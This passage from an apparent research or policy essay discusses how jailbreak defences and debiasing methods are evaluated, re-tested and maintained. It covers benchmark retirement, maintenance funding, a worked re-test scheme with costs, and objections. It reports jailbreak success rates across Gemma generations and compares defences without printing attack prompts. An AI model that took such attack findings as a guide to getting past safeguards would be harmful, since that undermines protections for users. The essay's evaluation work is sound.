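The danger is that authors will test a method widely and then limit their claims to the settings where it worked. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that a defence which paraphrases incoming prompts gave very different results on different models, although it used only two models and 20 prompts for each. Authors who had tested both models could truthfully report success on one and omit the other. A narrow scope can also leave out side effects. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) re-tested 11 published defences on six open models and measured needless refusals,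 lost ability and running costs along with safety. A defence that did well only on safety might still be useless in a product.

Conferences could limit this by setting a minimum scope for each kind of defence and asking authors to record the scope of their own defence before the final tests. Reviewers would still have to ask whether that scope covers what users care about, because even an accurately stated scope can be the wrong one. Hard debiasing, for example, achieved what was proved for it but left most of the bias in place.

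### Retiring benchmarks and paying for upkeep

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues proposed a way to retire benchmarks in 2025. To the reasons for retirement described earlier, San Joaquin and colleagues add unbalanced data and changes in the meaning of words or labels. Their process has three steps:

1. In assessment, the benchmark's developers or an outside body check regularly whether any of the reasons apply. Leaked items or a few wrong labels may call for a repair, whereas an irrelevant task usually calls for full retirement.
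2. In reporting, they publish the reasons, a timetable, an alternative test and advice on how to read old scores.
3. In notification, they mark the benchmark wherever people find it and tell its main users.

The group illustrates how this might work with a partly fictional notice about real flaws in SWE-bench, a programming test. An earlier check rejected 68.3% of the tasks it examined, for reasons such as vague instructions and unfair scoring. The notice tells users to switch to a corrected version and stop comparing old scores.

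Outside bodies matter in retiring benchmarks because many benchmark developers have moved on to other work. In one of the group's scenarios, a government safety institute asks a university team to retire a benchmark, but the team has run out of money. The institute waits for a set period, then writes the report and adds the benchmark to a public list. Developers can appeal and offer a repaired version. The group suggests that the European Union's AI Office keep such a list for tests of dangerous capabilities and require companies to update their model reports when a test is retired.

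The framework addresses neglect, but it provides no money for repairs and seems not to have been tried. It might even increase the number of new benchmarks, since every retirement leaves a gap to fill. It would also work less well for mitigations. A company can change tests at its next evaluation, but a debiasing method may be built into a model's training, and removing it could mean retraining the model. A public list of mitigations that have failed re-tests, with the models and versions involved, would still help people choose which mitigations to use.

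Paying maintainers would more directly address the problem that upkeep benefits others but not the person who does it. Zhang's call for investment includes maintenance, but no trial seems to have measured the results. If a typical project needs two days of work a month, one full-time engineer could maintain about ten projects. By contrast, NeurIPS requires authors to host new datasets where they will remain available, which prevents dead links but doesn't get broken code repaired.

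If code were maintained, researchers could re-test defences on new models on a schedule, but they would also need to update the attacks. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) attacked four generations of Google's Gemma models. Attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4, so newer models were not always safer. These rates are rough because the study used three runs per model. Attacks that had worked on one generation rarely worked on another, succeeding 1.4% to 7.9% of the time, so almost any defence would look good on a new model if testers reused old attacks.

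### More computing power and wider access

Shared computers would mainly help groups that want to try a mitigation on a large model. They wouldn't have prevented the failure of the debiasing methods for word embeddings and BERT, which failed on models that most universities could run. British grants for newcomers last at most three months, so they suit one-off projects better than a two-year series of re-tests, which would need several applications. The official evaluation of the British programme reported how many projects and universities the programme had served, which doesn't show whether the projects produced lasting mitigations.

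Wider access to closed models could let academics try training methods they now test only on open ones, but the direct result of the newest access programmes will be more evaluation. More modestly, companies could keep old versions of their models available to researchers. SAI found that some of the ICML papers depended on public models that had since disappeared.

### A worked example

Suppose a university group invents a training method that helps chatbots resist jailbreaks. Its paper declares this scope:

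- The method is for open-weight chat models with up to 10 billion parameters.
- Attackers write in English and get ten attempts at each harmful request.
- The share of requests that get a harmful answer falls by at least half.
- Refusals of harmless requests rise by no more than three percentage points, and scores on a general ability test fall by no more than two.

The funder chooses testers with no ties to the authors. The authors can help with installation but can't adjust the method. Each time, the testers write new attacks and apply the method to three models:

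| Months after publication | Models | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | The three in the paper | Can others get the same result? |
| 12 | Three released since the paper | Does the method work on newer models? |
| 24 | Three released in the past year | Does it still work, and does anyone use it? |

The main result for each model is

reduction = 1 − (rate of harmful answers with the method ÷ rate without it)

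If the testers make 1,000 harmful requests and the rate falls from 30% to 15%, the reduction is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 40% to 58%. With a simple pass mark of 50%, chance would determine whether the method passed. A fairer rule is to record a failure only if the whole interval lies below 50%, which here means a measured reduction of less than about 41%, and a pass only if the whole interval lies above 50%, which here means a reduction of more than about 59%. Results in between are inconclusive. With only 20 requests, the interval would be too wide to rule out the possibility that the method made the model worse.

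A method also fails if it exceeds either limit on side effects. If the code doesn't run after four hours of work and a request to the maintainer, the testers record a lapse in upkeep rather than a failure, because they have learned nothing about the method.

For computing costs, we assume that each model needs three training runs with different random seeds, and that each run costs the same as in the earlier example with an 8-billion-parameter model. Labor costs $400 a day, which is an invented figure. Each re-test takes ten days, and a maintainer works two days a month.

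computing = 3 re-tests × 9 runs × 16.1 hours × 1.125 × $1.86 = about $900

testers = 3 × 10 × $400 = $12,000

maintainer = 24 × 2 × $400 = $19,200

The total is about $32,100, of which computing is less than 3%. If each re-test cost $8,900, as SAI's median reproduction did, the total would be about $45,900. The funder sets this money aside when it awards the original grant, and it pays the testers and maintainer directly. Otherwise the group would be tempted to spend the money on its next paper.

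### Objections

Re-tests can become targets, as benchmarks can. Hugging Face's challenge awarded points for reproducing claims. For a paper about processing long texts, one participant gave ten ordinary mathematics problems to a small commercial model unconnected with the paper's method. The same participant submitted a similar test with five problems for a paper on detecting deception, and expected two points for each entry. Inventors of mitigations could also train on a re-test if they knew its contents. Testers can keep their requests secret until the inventors have submitted a final version, but then outsiders can't check the requests beforehand.

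Extra rules also burden small groups most. NeurIPS already requires dataset authors to supply a machine-readable description of the data's biases, limits and sensitive contents, and can reject a paper without review if its data are inaccessible. A two-year maintenance commitment may outlast a doctoral student's contract. The $32,100 in the example is about 38 times the computing bill for the original 8-billion-parameter study. Requiring a maintenance plan only for mitigations would give researchers another reason to write benchmarks, so conferences would do better to make the plan voluntary and fund it.

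A more basic objection is that academics may do most good as independent evaluators, leaving mitigations to companies that have the models, the money and the users. This division of labour is reasonable when a fix depends on private training data or has to go into a product. But instead of looking for new failures, evaluators could test whether companies' remedies work, for instance by trying Anthropic's advice-based training on open-weight models. They would then contribute to durable mitigations without having to invent them. Giving up on invention altogether would still be a mistake, because companies sometimes adopt academic methods, as they did with DPO.
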